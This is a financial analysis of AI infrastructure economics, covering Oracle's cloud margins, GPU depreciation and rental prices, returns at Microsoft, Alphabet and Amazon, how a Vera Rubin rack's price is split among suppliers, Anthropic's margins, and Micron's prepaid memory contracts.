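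Oracle replied at a meeting with analysts later that month. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, said that AI computing contracts would have a gross margin of 30% to 40% over their full term. Oracle gave the example of a six-year, $60 billion contract with a 35% margin.

The leaked figure covered one quarter, in which Oracle was opening new sites, while Magouyrk described whole contracts. In the rental example, if the provider bears a full year of costs but collects rent for only nine months, the first-year margin falls from 34% to 12%. This effect would also be strongest for the newest chips, on which Oracle was losing money.

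That makes Oracle's reply plausible, but the leak is also consistent with low prices. Oracle entered cloud computing late and may have won very large customers by charging them less. That would be less favourable for Oracle, because a low price would keep the margin down for the whole contract, whereas start-up costs would fade within a year or so of each site opening.

Oracle's later results don't settle the question, because its income statement combines accelerator rentals with the rest of its business. In the quarter to November 2025, its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 68% to $4.1 billion, capital spending was about $12 billion, and free cash flow was about negative $10 billion. Oracle was still adding capacity so quickly that start-up costs would have depressed its margin even if every contract was sound, so a clear test needs results from a large site that has been full for a year.

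### How long an accelerator earns money

Most large cloud companies depreciate servers over five or six years. Alphabet and Microsoft both moved from four years to six between mid-2022 and early 2023, which raised each company's operating profit by almost $4 billion in the first year. In early 2025 Amazon cut the estimated life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years.

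The assumed lifespan of servers matters more as spending grows. Every $100 billion of servers costs $16.7 billion a year in depreciation over six years, $20 billion over five and $33.3 billion over three. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, estimated in November 2025 that large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that new generations of Nvidia chips would make older ones obsolete in two or three years.

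Burry's argument is about economic life. A GPU may run for six years but be worthless after three if a newer one does the same work for less than the old one costs in electricity and space. Jensen Huang had made the same point in March 2025, when he joked that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

Operators answer that customers still rent much older chips. Nick Robbins, a CoreWeave executive, said the V100 and A100, which Nvidia launched in 2017 and 2020, were earning strong returns well beyond their expected lives. He was speaking on a panel described in The Information's *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*. The article is sponsored content, and all three panellists worked for companies that rent out GPUs. Longer chip lives make these companies' profits look higher and their loans look safer.

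Rental prices from autumn 2026 give a more independent check.

| GPU | Launched | Rent per hour | Date and type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $1.35–1.38 | 8 October, one provider's list price |
| H100 | 2022 | $2.73 | 8 October, same provider's list price |
| H100 | 2022 | $2.74 | Mid-October, index of transactions |
| H100 | 2022 | $3.53 | Mid-October, median advertised price |
| H100 | 2022 | $2.95 | 28 November, implied price |
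| H200 | 2023 | $6.88 | 28 November, implied price |
| B200 | 2024 | $9.52 | 28 November, implied price |

The October list prices come from *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026), a page by the provider Massed Compute. The other October figures come from *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). Advertised prices were 29% higher than the transaction index, so any single figure for H100 rent can be off by a quarter or more. The H200 figure looks especially unreliable. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, yet its implied rent was more than twice the H100's and had risen 14.7% in a week, while Massed Compute listed one version of it at $3.62 in October.

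On the same assumptions as the rental example, one A100 costs about $3,600 a year in power, space and staff. At $1.35 an hour, the owner covers that by renting it out for less than a third of the hours in a year. The A100 therefore passes the operators' test and is still worth running six years after Nvidia launched it, which is hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years.

The H100 matters more because providers bought far more of them. Suppose one cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network. At $2.95 an hour, with 90% of hours sold and a six-year life, its gross margin today is about 49%, higher than that of a new GB300 on a five-year contract. One-year H100 rents began their 40% rise just as Burry published his estimate.

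However, these prices reflect a shortage. Nishball and colleagues estimated that a GB300 produces 17 times the output of an H100. If renters could get as many GB300s as they wanted at $3.50 an hour, an H100 would be worth only about 21 cents an hour. Even if the GB300 rented for $10.85, an H100 would be worth only 64 cents. Both figures are below the roughly 67 cents it costs to run an H100 for each hour sold, so its owner would do better to switch it off.

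The 17-fold gap comes from one large model running with software that suits the newer hardware, and other work shows smaller gaps. At the same precision, a GB300's raw speed is only about two and a half times that of an H100. On that basis, an H100 would be worth $1.40 an hour when a GB300 costs $3.50. That would still cover the H100's running costs, but the $40,000 machine would have a gross margin of about −8%.

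Today's rents therefore disprove the strongest version of the critics' claim, that chips stop earning after two or three years regardless of the market. But a six-year life may still be too long for chips bought in 2026, which cost more and will be five years old in 2031, when supply may have caught up with demand.

Long contracts move the risk of obsolescence from the provider to the customer, but only if the customer can keep paying until the contract ends. If a customer rents the GB300 for five years and pays throughout, the owner has only one-sixth of the purchase price, about $11,700, left to recover in the sixth year, and breaks even at a rent of about $2.30 an hour that year. A provider that rents by the hour or the month has to recover most of the $70,000 at market rates.

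### Whether returns rose after the hyperscalers bought GPUs

In December 2025 the investor Gavin Baker argued on a podcast that AI spending had already paid off. He said that the largest buyers of GPUs are public companies with audited accounts, and that their return on invested capital was higher than before they increased their spending. According to the notes to Invest Like the Best's *Gavin Baker*, he runs Atreides Management and has covered Nvidia for more than two decades. His firm invests in technology companies, so he has a financial interest in persuading other investors that the spending pays off.

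The table tests the claim on Microsoft and Alphabet, using the annual accounts available when he made it. As in the Nvidia calculation, invested capital excludes cash and investments and treats leases as operating liabilities. The last row adds cash and investments back. All capital figures are for the end of the year.

| | Microsoft, year to June 2023 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Alphabet, 2022 | Alphabet, 2024 |
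|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOPAT | $72 billion | $106 billion | $63 billion | $94 billion |
| Invested capital | $132 billion | $277 billion | $127 billion | $202 billion |
| ROIC | 54% | 38% | 50% | 46% |
| Return including cash and investments | 28% | 27% | 23% | 28% |

ROIC fell at both companies. Profit grew by almost half at each, but invested capital grew by 60% at Alphabet and more than doubled at Microsoft. Baker's claim holds for Alphabet only on the broader measure, which includes cash. Alphabet spent some of its cash on data centres and returned much of the rest to shareholders, so its total capital grew more slowly than its operating capital. Spending cash on a data centre raises the broader return if the data centre earns more than the cash earned in interest, which is easy to achieve.

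Microsoft's decline isn't all due to AI. It bought the games company Activision Blizzard in October 2023 for about $62 billion after deducting Activision's cash. Without that sum, its 2025 return would have been about 49%, only five percentage points lower than in 2023. But Microsoft leases a growing share of its data centres, and counting those leases as capital would reduce its 2025 return more than its 2023 return. Alphabet's 2024 return is also slightly inflated relative to the earlier year, because the company moved to a six-year server life between the two.

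The spending had not made either company a poor business by 2025, since a return of 38% or 46% is still several times what investors normally require. But most of these profits come from advertising and software businesses that predate the boom, so a high average return is weak evidence about the return on GPUs. Baker responds that GPUs also improved the older businesses, for example by helping to select better advertisements. That is probably true to some extent, though company accounts can't separate this effect from ordinary growth or cost cutting.

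Return on new investment is a better test, and AWS's results allow a rough estimate. AWS's operating income in the September 2026 quarter was $6.3 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $25 billion annualized. Amazon spent about $116 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025 and $211 billion in the following year. The extra annualized income, before tax, equals 22% of the first year's spending and 12% of the second year's.

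The 22% figure is probably more accurate, since a data centre takes a year or more to build and fill. The return on new cloud capacity could be higher than either figure, because Amazon's spending includes warehouses and robots, and some of it replaced old equipment. It could also be lower, because some of the extra income may have come from higher prices or fuller use of machines that AWS already owned. Still, the estimate suggests that Amazon was earning an acceptable return on its new capital, though well below the 38% to 54% that Microsoft and Alphabet earned on average.

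Capital spending has grown so fast since Baker spoke that the 2025 accounts are no longer a good guide. Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment exceeded $51 billion in the third quarter of 2026, D'Innocenzio reported, about as much as in all of 2024. Amazon spent $75.9 billion that quarter and expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Amazon's managers say they expect excellent returns. If most of the spending goes on servers with a six-year life, that one quarter will add roughly $9 billion a year to Alphabet's depreciation and $13 billion to Amazon's, which the companies will have to earn back before the new capital makes any profit.

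## How the price of one AI server is divided

The price a cloud provider pays for a rack of accelerators includes several companies' margins. When memory makers raise their prices, the accelerator designer can absorb the increase, pass it on, or pass it on with a markup.

### How one price increase moves through the chain

Suppose a designer sells a server for 100 and pays 25 for everything in it, including 10 for memory. If the price of memory doubles, the designer's costs rise to 35.

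| Designer's response | Price | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| Keeps the old price | 100 | 35 | 65 | 65% |
| Passes on the extra 10 | 110 | 35 | 75 | 68.2% |
| Keeps the 75% margin | 140 | 35 | 105 | 75% |

If a designer raises its price by exactly the extra 10 in costs, it earns the same profit on each server, but its margin falls by almost seven percentage points. So a falling margin is weak evidence that a designer is losing profit to its suppliers. If costs rose by 3.4 and the designer raised its price by the same amount, its margin would fall from 75% to 72.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast for its next fiscal year.

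To keep its margin at 75%, the designer has to raise the price by 40, four times the increase in its costs. The memory maker gets 10 of that and the designer gets 30, although the server is the same. Percentage margins compound along the supply chain. If a memory maker with an 83% gross margin spends $1 making a chip, it charges $5.90. A designer with a 75% margin then charges $23.50 for the same chip inside a server.

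When two sellers in a row each have the power to set prices, each adds its own markup. Economists call this double marginalisation, and it can leave both sellers worse off. Suppose a product costs 20 to make, and buyers would take 100 units at a price of zero and one fewer for each 1 added to the price. A single company that made and sold it would earn the most by charging 60, selling 40 units for a profit of 1,600.

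Now suppose one company makes the product and another resells it. The maker does best by charging the reseller 60, and the reseller then does best by charging 80. They sell only 20 units. The maker earns 800 and the reseller 400, so together they earn a quarter less than the single company, and buyers pay a third more. This happens because each company sets its markup without considering the sales the other loses as a result.

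In a shortage where factories can make only 20 units, the price is 80 and the total profit is 1,200 whether there is one company or two. The markups determine how the companies split the profit but don't affect how many units buyers receive. AI servers in late 2026 are closer to this case, because wafers, packaging and memory limit output. Double marginalisation would do more harm once supply recovers, because high markups would then keep factories from selling all they could make.

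### What a buyer pays for a Vera Rubin rack

Morgan Stanley estimated that a large cloud company pays about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, up from about $4 million for the earlier GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The headline's 485% is a mistake, since the article itself gives 435%. The table combines line items from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* with totals from PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*.

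| Part | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack | Share of Vera Rubin price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs | $2.52 million | $3.96 million | 51% |
| Memory | $0.37 million | $2.00 million | 26% |
| 36 CPUs | – | $0.18 million | 2% |
| Circuit boards | $0.04 million | $0.12 million | 1% |
| Switches, networking, power, cooling and other parts | – | $1.54 million | 20% |
| Total | about $4 million | $7.80 million | 100% |

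These figures are the prices a cloud company pays, although both articles describe them as the cost of building the rack. The $55,000 for each GPU includes Nvidia's margin. GPUs made up about 65% of the price of the GB200 rack two generations ago, according to Longport. They now account for a smaller share, even though each one costs 57% more than in the GB300.

It's unclear which memory the $2 million covers. Mujtaba describes it as HBM plus LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM attached to the CPUs. Tom's Hardware attributes it mainly to LPDDR5X and about $1 million of NAND storage, and mentions the HBM separately as part of the GPUs. The second account is more likely, because Nvidia sells each GPU and its HBM as one package. If it is right, memory including HBM makes up more than 26% of the price.

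### What the same rack costs Nvidia

TrendForce (2026) reported in July that the brokerage GF Securities put the bill of materials, the cost of the parts, at $2.1 million. Subtracting that from Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million leaves $5.7 million, a gross margin of 73%. Nvidia's reported margin is about 75%, so the two estimates are roughly consistent. Some of the $5.7 million goes to server assemblers and to makers of power and cooling equipment, but Nvidia gets most of it.

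The analysts disagree more about memory. GF Securities estimated that memory would make up 29% of the bill, or about $0.6 million, unless Nvidia reduced the amount in each rack. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives an estimate of $38,902 for a Superchip, which combines two GPUs with one CPU. Memory accounts for $24,297 of that, or about $0.9 million across the 36 Superchips in a rack.

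If memory makers earned the 83% gross margin of Micron's cloud unit, their gross profit would be $0.5 million to $0.7 million a rack. The rest of each Superchip costs $14,605, or about $0.5 million a rack. If all of that went to TSMC, its gross profit would be about $0.35 million. Nvidia therefore earns several times as much on a rack as its memory suppliers and TSMC combined.

Nvidia wants memory to make up no more than 20% of the bill, according to TrendForce. If its other costs stayed the same, it would have to spend nearly 40% less on memory than GF Securities estimates. It was reportedly considering smaller, 96-gigabyte modules for the CPUs. These would give customers less memory in each rack, which is another way of passing on a price increase.

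Nvidia will find that target harder to reach if HBM4 triples in price to $53 a gigabyte by 2027, as the research firm Bernstein forecast. The 20.7 terabytes in a rack would then cost about $1.1 million instead of $0.37 million, raising the bill of materials from $2.1 million to $2.8 million. If Nvidia raised the price by only the extra cost, its margin on the rack would fall to about 67%. To reach 72.5%, it would have to charge about $10.3 million. Bernstein estimates that a rack could cost $9.1 million.

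### SemiAnalysis's case that Nvidia charges too little

SemiAnalysis sells estimates of this kind, including a line-by-line cost model of the Vera Rubin rack advertised in *VR NVL72 BoM + Power*. In the free part of their May 2026 article, Nishball and colleagues argued that Nvidia was undercharging for the system. They estimated its capital cost at $38.10 per watt, up only slightly from $37.40 for the GB300, even though memory prices had risen sixfold over the previous year. New accelerators usually cost more per watt than old ones because they do more work with the same electricity.

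The price per rack can be much higher even if the cost per watt is nearly flat, because each GPU's power rating rose from 1,400 to 2,300 watts. But Morgan Stanley's rack prices, divided by the total power rating of the 72 GPUs, come to about $40 per watt for the GB300 and $47 for Vera Rubin, a rise of 19%. The SemiAnalysis estimate may be out of date, since Tom's Hardware had heard in late March that a Vera Rubin rack was priced at about $7 million, which would be a rise of only about 6% per watt.

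Nishball and colleagues thought Nvidia could recover more of the value through memory. In the GB300, Nvidia soldered the CPU's memory to the board and sold the two together at a gross margin of about 75%. Vera Rubin uses plug-in memory modules called SOCAMM, which Nvidia can price separately and reprice as the market changes. Nishball and colleagues considered a 60% margin on the modules reasonable.

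A rack contains 54 terabytes of this memory, which costs Nvidia about $540,000 at an assumed price of $10 a gigabyte. If Nvidia takes a 60% gross margin, the buyer pays $1.35 million for the memory. Nvidia's gross profit on it is then $810,000, more than the memory maker's entire revenue from it. A 75% margin would raise the price of the memory to $2.16 million and the price of the rack by about a tenth. This is double marginalisation, because Nvidia adds its margin to a price that already includes the memory maker's.

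Nishball and colleagues compared the $4.92 an hour that a cloud provider needs to charge for a Vera Rubin GPU with the $12.25 that a customer could pay before a GB300 became cheaper for the same amount of calculation. Over a year, the difference is worth about $4 million per rack, which Nvidia, the cloud provider and the customer can divide. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Nvidia could raise server prices by about 40% and still leave the other two better off than with a GB300.

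They suggested that Nvidia was holding back from raising prices to avoid attention from competition regulators and discourage customers from moving to other chips. They argued that memory would attract less scrutiny than GPUs because Nvidia doesn't dominate that market. Nvidia's later decision to raise some server prices by more than 15% supports their view that customers would accept an increase, though this increase is well short of 40%.

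### Whether the value moved to AI developers

If Nvidia and TSMC charge less than their customers would pay, companies further along the chain can keep the difference. Nishball and colleagues argued that AI developers were now doing so, after earning almost nothing in 2025. Their main evidence was Anthropic's gross margin on inference, which they estimated had risen from 38% to over 70% during the first months of 2026. This margin is the share of customers' payments for a model's output that remains after the cost of the computing that produces it.

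The margin rose even though Anthropic had cut prices. In November 2025 it launched Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), a third of the price of earlier Opus models. Nishball and colleagues attributed the increase to lower costs. In their tests, software changes alone raised the output of one Nvidia B300 GPU from about 1,000 tokens a second to 14,000. Customers were also moving from Anthropic's cheaper models to Opus.

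Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 supports the claim about margins. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion and cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of the year, which gives a gross margin of 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* has the same figure in its headline. Cost of revenue had grown by 135% in a year while revenue grew fourteenfold, so the margin a year earlier must have been about 12%.

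An estimate based on hardware costs gives a similar result. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated gross margins of 83% to 89% on Anthropic's list prices. The calculation relies on guesses about model sizes, so it is a useful check but not strong evidence on its own.

Before the filing, however, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a gross margin of only about 44% for the second quarter. The two figures probably differ because they count different costs. According to The Synthesis AI's *The Margin*, Anthropic had reportedly projected spending 56 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue that quarter, which leaves 44 cents. That spending includes training new models as well as serving customers.

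The table uses the broader definition. It is based on figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, with the first two quarters' computing costs calculated from its totals and ratios.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | All computing and infrastructure | Left after computing | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 28% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 52% | $1.0 billion |
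| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% | −$0.6 billion |

In the first half of the year, Anthropic's cost of revenue equaled only about a quarter of its computing bill. Developers replace their models every few months, so a company that stopped training would soon have little to sell at an 85% margin. Treating the rest of that bill as an investment would make sense if a trained model earned money for many years. The broader figure is therefore a better measure of how much of the chain's profit Anthropic keeps.

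Estimates of what a developer earns from a single rack depend heavily on how margin is defined. Renting a Vera Rubin rack for five years costs about $14 million at $4.92 an hour for each GPU, with 90% of hours billed. A developer that sold all of the rack's output at a 70% margin would collect $47 million and keep $33 million after rent. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of revenue to all computing, the same rack would bring in $24 million, leaving $10 million for staff, sales and everything else.

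Anthropic's third quarter was also worse than its second. It bought $5.0 billion of computing, about half of its total, under short-term commitments, which the amended filing says "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The extra money went to cloud providers with spare capacity. If multi-year contracts would have cost half as much, Anthropic would have had 57% of its revenue left after paying for computing, instead of 42%.

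Customers also took a share through price cuts and contractual discounts, which reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Nishball and colleagues had expected competition to put little pressure on the best models, and thought Anthropic could raise the price of Opus or sell more expensive models. Anthropic does now sell a more expensive model, Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens, but it charges $4 for Opus 5.5, a fifth less than it did for Opus 4.5.

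SemiAnalysis had forecast a profit of over $1 billion for the quarter, but Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million. The forecast was more accurate than the reported loss suggests, because the loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

OpenAI's finances offer less support for the claim. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and paid about 81% of its cost of revenue to Microsoft. The Synthesis AI reports that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to about 33% in early 2026. These figures are older and less reliable than Anthropic's, but they suggest Nishball and colleagues generalised from one unusually successful company.

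### Profit in dollars for the same quarter

The table compares companies for July to September 2026, or the nearest quarter each one reports. For SK hynix and Samsung it shows operating profit, the figure they reported most prominently, so their gross profit must be higher.

| Layer | Company | Revenue | Gross profit | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC | $47 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
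| Memory | Samsung's chip division | $111 billion | over $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Memory | SK hynix | $79 billion | over $63 billion | $63 billion |
| Memory | Micron | $54 billion | $47 billion | $44 billion |
| Accelerator designer | Nvidia | $116 billion | $87 billion | $77 billion |
| Cloud provider | AWS | $46 billion | – | $18 billion |
| Cloud provider | CoreWeave | $3.7 billion | – | $0.2 billion |
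| AI developer | Anthropic | $17 billion | about $14 billion at an 85% margin | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's 85% gross margin was close to Micron's 87%, but Micron's gross profit was more than three times as large. If Anthropic counted all its computing as a cost of revenue, its gross profit would be only $7 billion. Suppliers still collected most of the money in 2026, although developers may have had the fastest-growing margins in the chain.

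The three memory makers earned far more than Nvidia in total, although Nvidia keeps much more of the price of each rack. Their sales outside data centres explain only part of this. Even if only half of their operating profit came from data centres, that half would be about $93 billion, more than Nvidia earned from everything it sells.

The timing of supply contracts also affects how much of a server's price goes to memory makers. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Nvidia paid about $8 a gigabyte for SOCAMM memory in the first quarter of 2026, under a long-term agreement. SOCAMM modules use LPDDR5X, which normally costs more than DDR5. Yet when Tom's Hardware described the Vera Rubin rack, DDR5 cost $12 to $16 a gigabyte on contract and about $20 on the spot market. Nvidia paid well below the market price partly because it ordered early and partly because it was the only large buyer of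 these modules. At $20 a gigabyte, the memory for one rack would have cost Nvidia about $650,000 more.

That protection lasts only until the contract ends. Nvidia will then have to match what other memory buyers would pay, as it does for HBM. But its customers have few alternatives during the shortage, so it can pass on much of the increase to them.

TSMC has the bargaining power to take a larger share, but it has restrained its prices, so its gross profit was only about a third of Nvidia's. Cloud providers have gained less than current rental prices suggest because many are still bound by older multi-year contracts.

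Anthropic can lower its costs by reserving computing years ahead, but 70% by value of the $630 billion of contracts examined in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) cannot be cancelled. Kahn reported that much of its revenue comes from customers who can leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, against $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due within a year. If customers use less or demand lower prices, Anthropic's margin will fall before its suppliers' margins do.

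## How prepaid supply contracts work

Memory makers now want binding commitments like Anthropic's from their own customers, often backed by cash. This is new for Micron. In its 2025 fiscal year, nearly all its contracts were short-term, with payment due soon after delivery, according to *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*, a note in its accounts.

### One contract from deposit to default

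Suppose a server maker agrees to buy 10 million memory modules a year for five years. The price per module follows the market between a floor of $50 and a ceiling of $100. The buyer pays a refundable deposit of $500 million. At the floor price, the five years of purchases total $2.5 billion, so the deposit is 20% of the contract's minimum value.

The buyer pays the deposit soon after signing. Unless the contract restricts its use, the supplier can spend the money on a factory or keep it in the bank. The supplier then plans its output around the promised volumes, and other customers compete for what is left.

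Once deliveries begin, the price limits decide who gains from the contract.

| Market price | Contract price | Effect on the buyer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $130 | $100 | Saves $300 million |
| $70 | $70 | None |
| $30 | $50 | Pays $200 million extra |

In some contracts, the buyer pays each bill in full and the supplier returns the deposit later. For example, a supplier holding a $500 million deposit on a five-year contract might return half at the end of the fourth year and half at the end of the fifth. Other contracts credit the deposit against purchases, so the supplier would deduct $100 million a year from the buyer's bills. The buyer pays the same total either way, but gets its money back sooner with credits.

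Suppose the market price has fallen to $20 by the end of the third year. The buyer still has to take 20 million modules, which cost $1 billion at the floor price and $400 million on the open market. Breaking the contract and buying on the open market would save it $600 million. If the supplier keeps the $500 million deposit, the saving shrinks to $100 million, and the supplier can still sue for the rest of its loss. At any market price above $25, the buyer would lose more by forfeiting the deposit than it would save on modules.

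At the start of the contract, the same deposit has to secure 50 million modules, so the buyer would gain by leaving if the market price were anywhere below $40. A deposit held until late in the contract therefore protects the supplier best in the later years, when new factories are most likely to have pushed prices down.

The supplier can also default, either because it has a production problem or because it sells the modules to someone else when the market price is far above the ceiling. The buyer can then demand its deposit back, but if the supplier has spent the money and becomes insolvent, the buyer may have to claim it alongside other creditors.

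### Deposits, guarantees and promises to buy

Companies often announce several of these terms together, although only two of them involve cash at the start.

| Term | What it does | When cash moves |
|---|---|---|
| Credited prepayment | Pays for part of later deliveries | Before delivery; later bills are smaller |
| Refundable deposit | Secures the buyer's promise | Before delivery; the supplier returns it later |
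| Letter of credit | Commits a bank to pay if the buyer doesn't | Only after a default |
| Take-or-pay clause | Makes the buyer pay for an agreed volume even if it refuses delivery | When each payment falls due |
| Price floor or ceiling | Limits how far the price can move | No separate payment |
| Purchase commitment | Obliges the buyer to purchase in future | Mostly on or after delivery |

In the example, the $500 million deposit secures the $2.5 billion of minimum purchases and brings the supplier no extra revenue, so the two amounts should not be added together.

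How well a take-or-pay clause protects the supplier depends on its price terms. If the price can fall as far as the market does, the buyer has committed to a volume but the supplier doesn't know what it will earn. A price floor without a binding volume is just as weak, because the buyer can order less when the price is high.

### Micron's agreements

In June 2026 Micron announced 16 strategic customer agreements. Its executives described the terms on a conference call, transcribed in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*.

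| Term | Micron's agreements in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customers | Four very large, three medium-sized, nine smaller ones in the car industry |
| Length | Usually 2026 to the end of 2030; generally three years for the car industry |
| Volume | About 20% of Micron's DRAM and a third of its NAND over the period |
| Obligation | Take-or-pay, for specific volumes |
| Price in the largest agreements | Ceiling at the market price of April–June 2026 for existing products; floor for the whole term |
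| Price in several others | Fixed, or set by the market with no limits |
| New products | Price premiums to be negotiated later |
| Minimum revenue | About $100 billion, from 14 of the 16 agreements |
| Security | About $18 billion of cash deposits and $4 billion of letters of credit |
| Return of deposits | Mostly in the second half of the term |

S&P Global (2026) reported that General Motors has one of the automotive agreements. The agreements without price limits account for a modest part of the revenue.

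The $18 billion was a projection, and Micron did not yet have most of the cash. Its chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, said it had received more than $400 million in the quarter to May and expected about $10 billion in the following quarter.

Spread over the remaining four and a half years, the $100 billion comes to about $22 billion a year, or a tenth of Micron's sales at the rate of its latest quarter. By September Micron had 26 agreements with minimum revenue of about $150 billion, which raises the share to roughly 16%. Micron expects to earn well above the minimum, which it would receive only if every customer bought the smallest permitted volume at the lowest permitted price.

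Micron won't disclose the floor price, but it said its gross margin at the floor would be well above its peak in any past cycle. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, put that peak at about 62%. He estimated a floor of about $700 for a 64-gigabyte server module that was then selling for $1,500. If Micron's costs stayed at their May-quarter level, a price cut of that size would lower its gross margin from 85% to about 68%.

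Micron's other figures roughly support Sankar's estimate. Chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said the agreements covered about a quarter of revenue. Micron was forecasting revenue of $50 billion for the next three months, so the agreements would account for about $12.5 billion of that, or $50 billion a year at the same rate. The contractual minimum of $22 billion a year is 44% of that annual figure, close to Sankar's 47%. The match could be partly luck, since volumes and products will change over five years.

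The ceiling may already be saving the largest customers money, because Micron's DRAM prices kept rising in the quarter after it signed most of these agreements. Micron expects the agreements to cover half or more of its revenue once it has completed all the planned ones. About 40% of its revenue would then have a fixed price or a ceiling at or near spring 2026 levels, so Micron is giving up a good deal of the gain from any further price rise in return for the floor.

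### What Micron can do with the deposits

Murphy told analysts that the deposits were "not a prepayment", meaning that customers cannot use them to pay their bills. Micron returns the money as both sides carry out the agreement. The cash is unrestricted in the meantime, so Micron can spend it on factories.

It's less clear whether a customer that leaves gets its deposit back. Fortune (2026) reported that it does not. But when Joseph Moore, a Morgan Stanley analyst, asked whether Micron could take the cash after a cancellation, Murphy did not answer directly. He called the deposit a separate commitment that reflected a binding agreement. S&P Global describes the deposits as tied to the take-or-pay terms. Micron can probably keep at least part of the money, since a deposit it had to return after a default would give it little protection.

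If Micron could keep all the cash and collect on the letters of credit, the $22 billion would cover 22% of the minimum purchases. Early in the term, a customer would gain by leaving only if the market price fell more than 22% below the floor. Once customers had bought 40% of the minimum, the price would have to fall more than 37% below the floor. These figures are averages, and a customer that had paid a smaller deposit would have a stronger reason to leave. They also exclude any damages Micron could win in court.

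Sandisk's long-term agreements for NAND also combine price floors with financial guarantees from customers. A guarantee protects Sandisk against default much as a deposit does, but it gives the company no money to build with.

SK hynix has agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, a larger share of output than Micron had committed in June. That share measures volume and doesn't reflect price, and it's unclear how much cash, if any, the customers have paid in advance. A customer that reserves capacity at the market price at delivery takes on much less risk than one that accepts a price floor.

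### Nvidia's $279 billion of commitments

Nvidia buys under this kind of contract. At the end of July 2026, it had committed $279 billion for supply and capacity, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Nine months earlier, its supply-related commitments were $50.3 billion, according to the finance chief's commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. The commitments grew more than fivefold while Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew 69%.

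The new total of $279 billion would last Nvidia about 16 months, even at the growth it expects. Its results and forecast for the current fiscal year add up to about $424 billion of revenue. If revenue grows 75% next year and gross margin is 72.5%, its cost of revenue would be about $204 billion.

Nvidia has probably prepaid only a small part of its July commitments. On 26 April 2026 it had $3.9 billion of prepaid expenses and other current assets, which includes items unrelated to supply but excludes prepayments for deliveries more than a year away. In January 2024 Nvidia had about $5 billion of prepaid supply and capacity agreements, split almost evenly between deliveries within a year and later ones, and $16 billion of outstanding obligations. If the split was similar in April 2026, Nvidia had prepaid at most about $8 billion, or 3% of the July commitments. The share could be higher now,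 because memory makers collected large deposits over the summer and Nvidia is one of their biggest customers.

Nvidia keeps prepayments low because a promise to buy secures the parts and lets it hold its cash until delivery. It could afford to prepay more, having returned about $26.0 billion to shareholders in the July quarter alone. Suppliers accept the promise because they expect Nvidia to keep it. A small neocloud would have to pay more up front for the same volume.

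Nvidia has funded some optical suppliers by buying their shares. In March 2026 it agreed to invest $2 billion in each of the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent. Nvidia also made purchase commitments worth billions of dollars and received rights to future laser capacity. The suppliers can use the investment to build factories, and Nvidia gains if their shares rise. They never have to return the money or deduct it from Nvidia's bills, even if the shares fall.

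Nvidia's supply commitments don't include the $29 billion it has agreed to pay for rented cloud computing or its guarantee of up to $105 billion for the OpenAI campus in Ohio. The guarantee works more like a letter of credit because Nvidia has to pay only if another company fails to.

### Advances to neoclouds

Cloud customers pay in advance because a neocloud often cannot buy the accelerators until someone provides the money, whereas a memory maker with an 87% gross margin could build factories from its own profits. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus described take-or-pay contracts, usually lasting two to five years, in which customers typically prepaid 15% to 25% of the total value.

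In the earlier example, the owner of a GB300 rented at $3.50 an hour collects $27,600 a year, or $138,000 over five years. A 20% prepayment equals one year's rent and covers 39% of the $70,000 purchase price, so the owner has to raise only $42,400 from lenders and shareholders.

However, the prepayment counts toward the rent. If the owner credits it evenly over the five years, the customer pays only about $22,100 in cash each year, while power, space and staff cost the same. The owner has a smaller loan but also less cash coming in to repay it. Delaying the credits until the third year would leave the owner more cash in the first two years, when the loan is largest.

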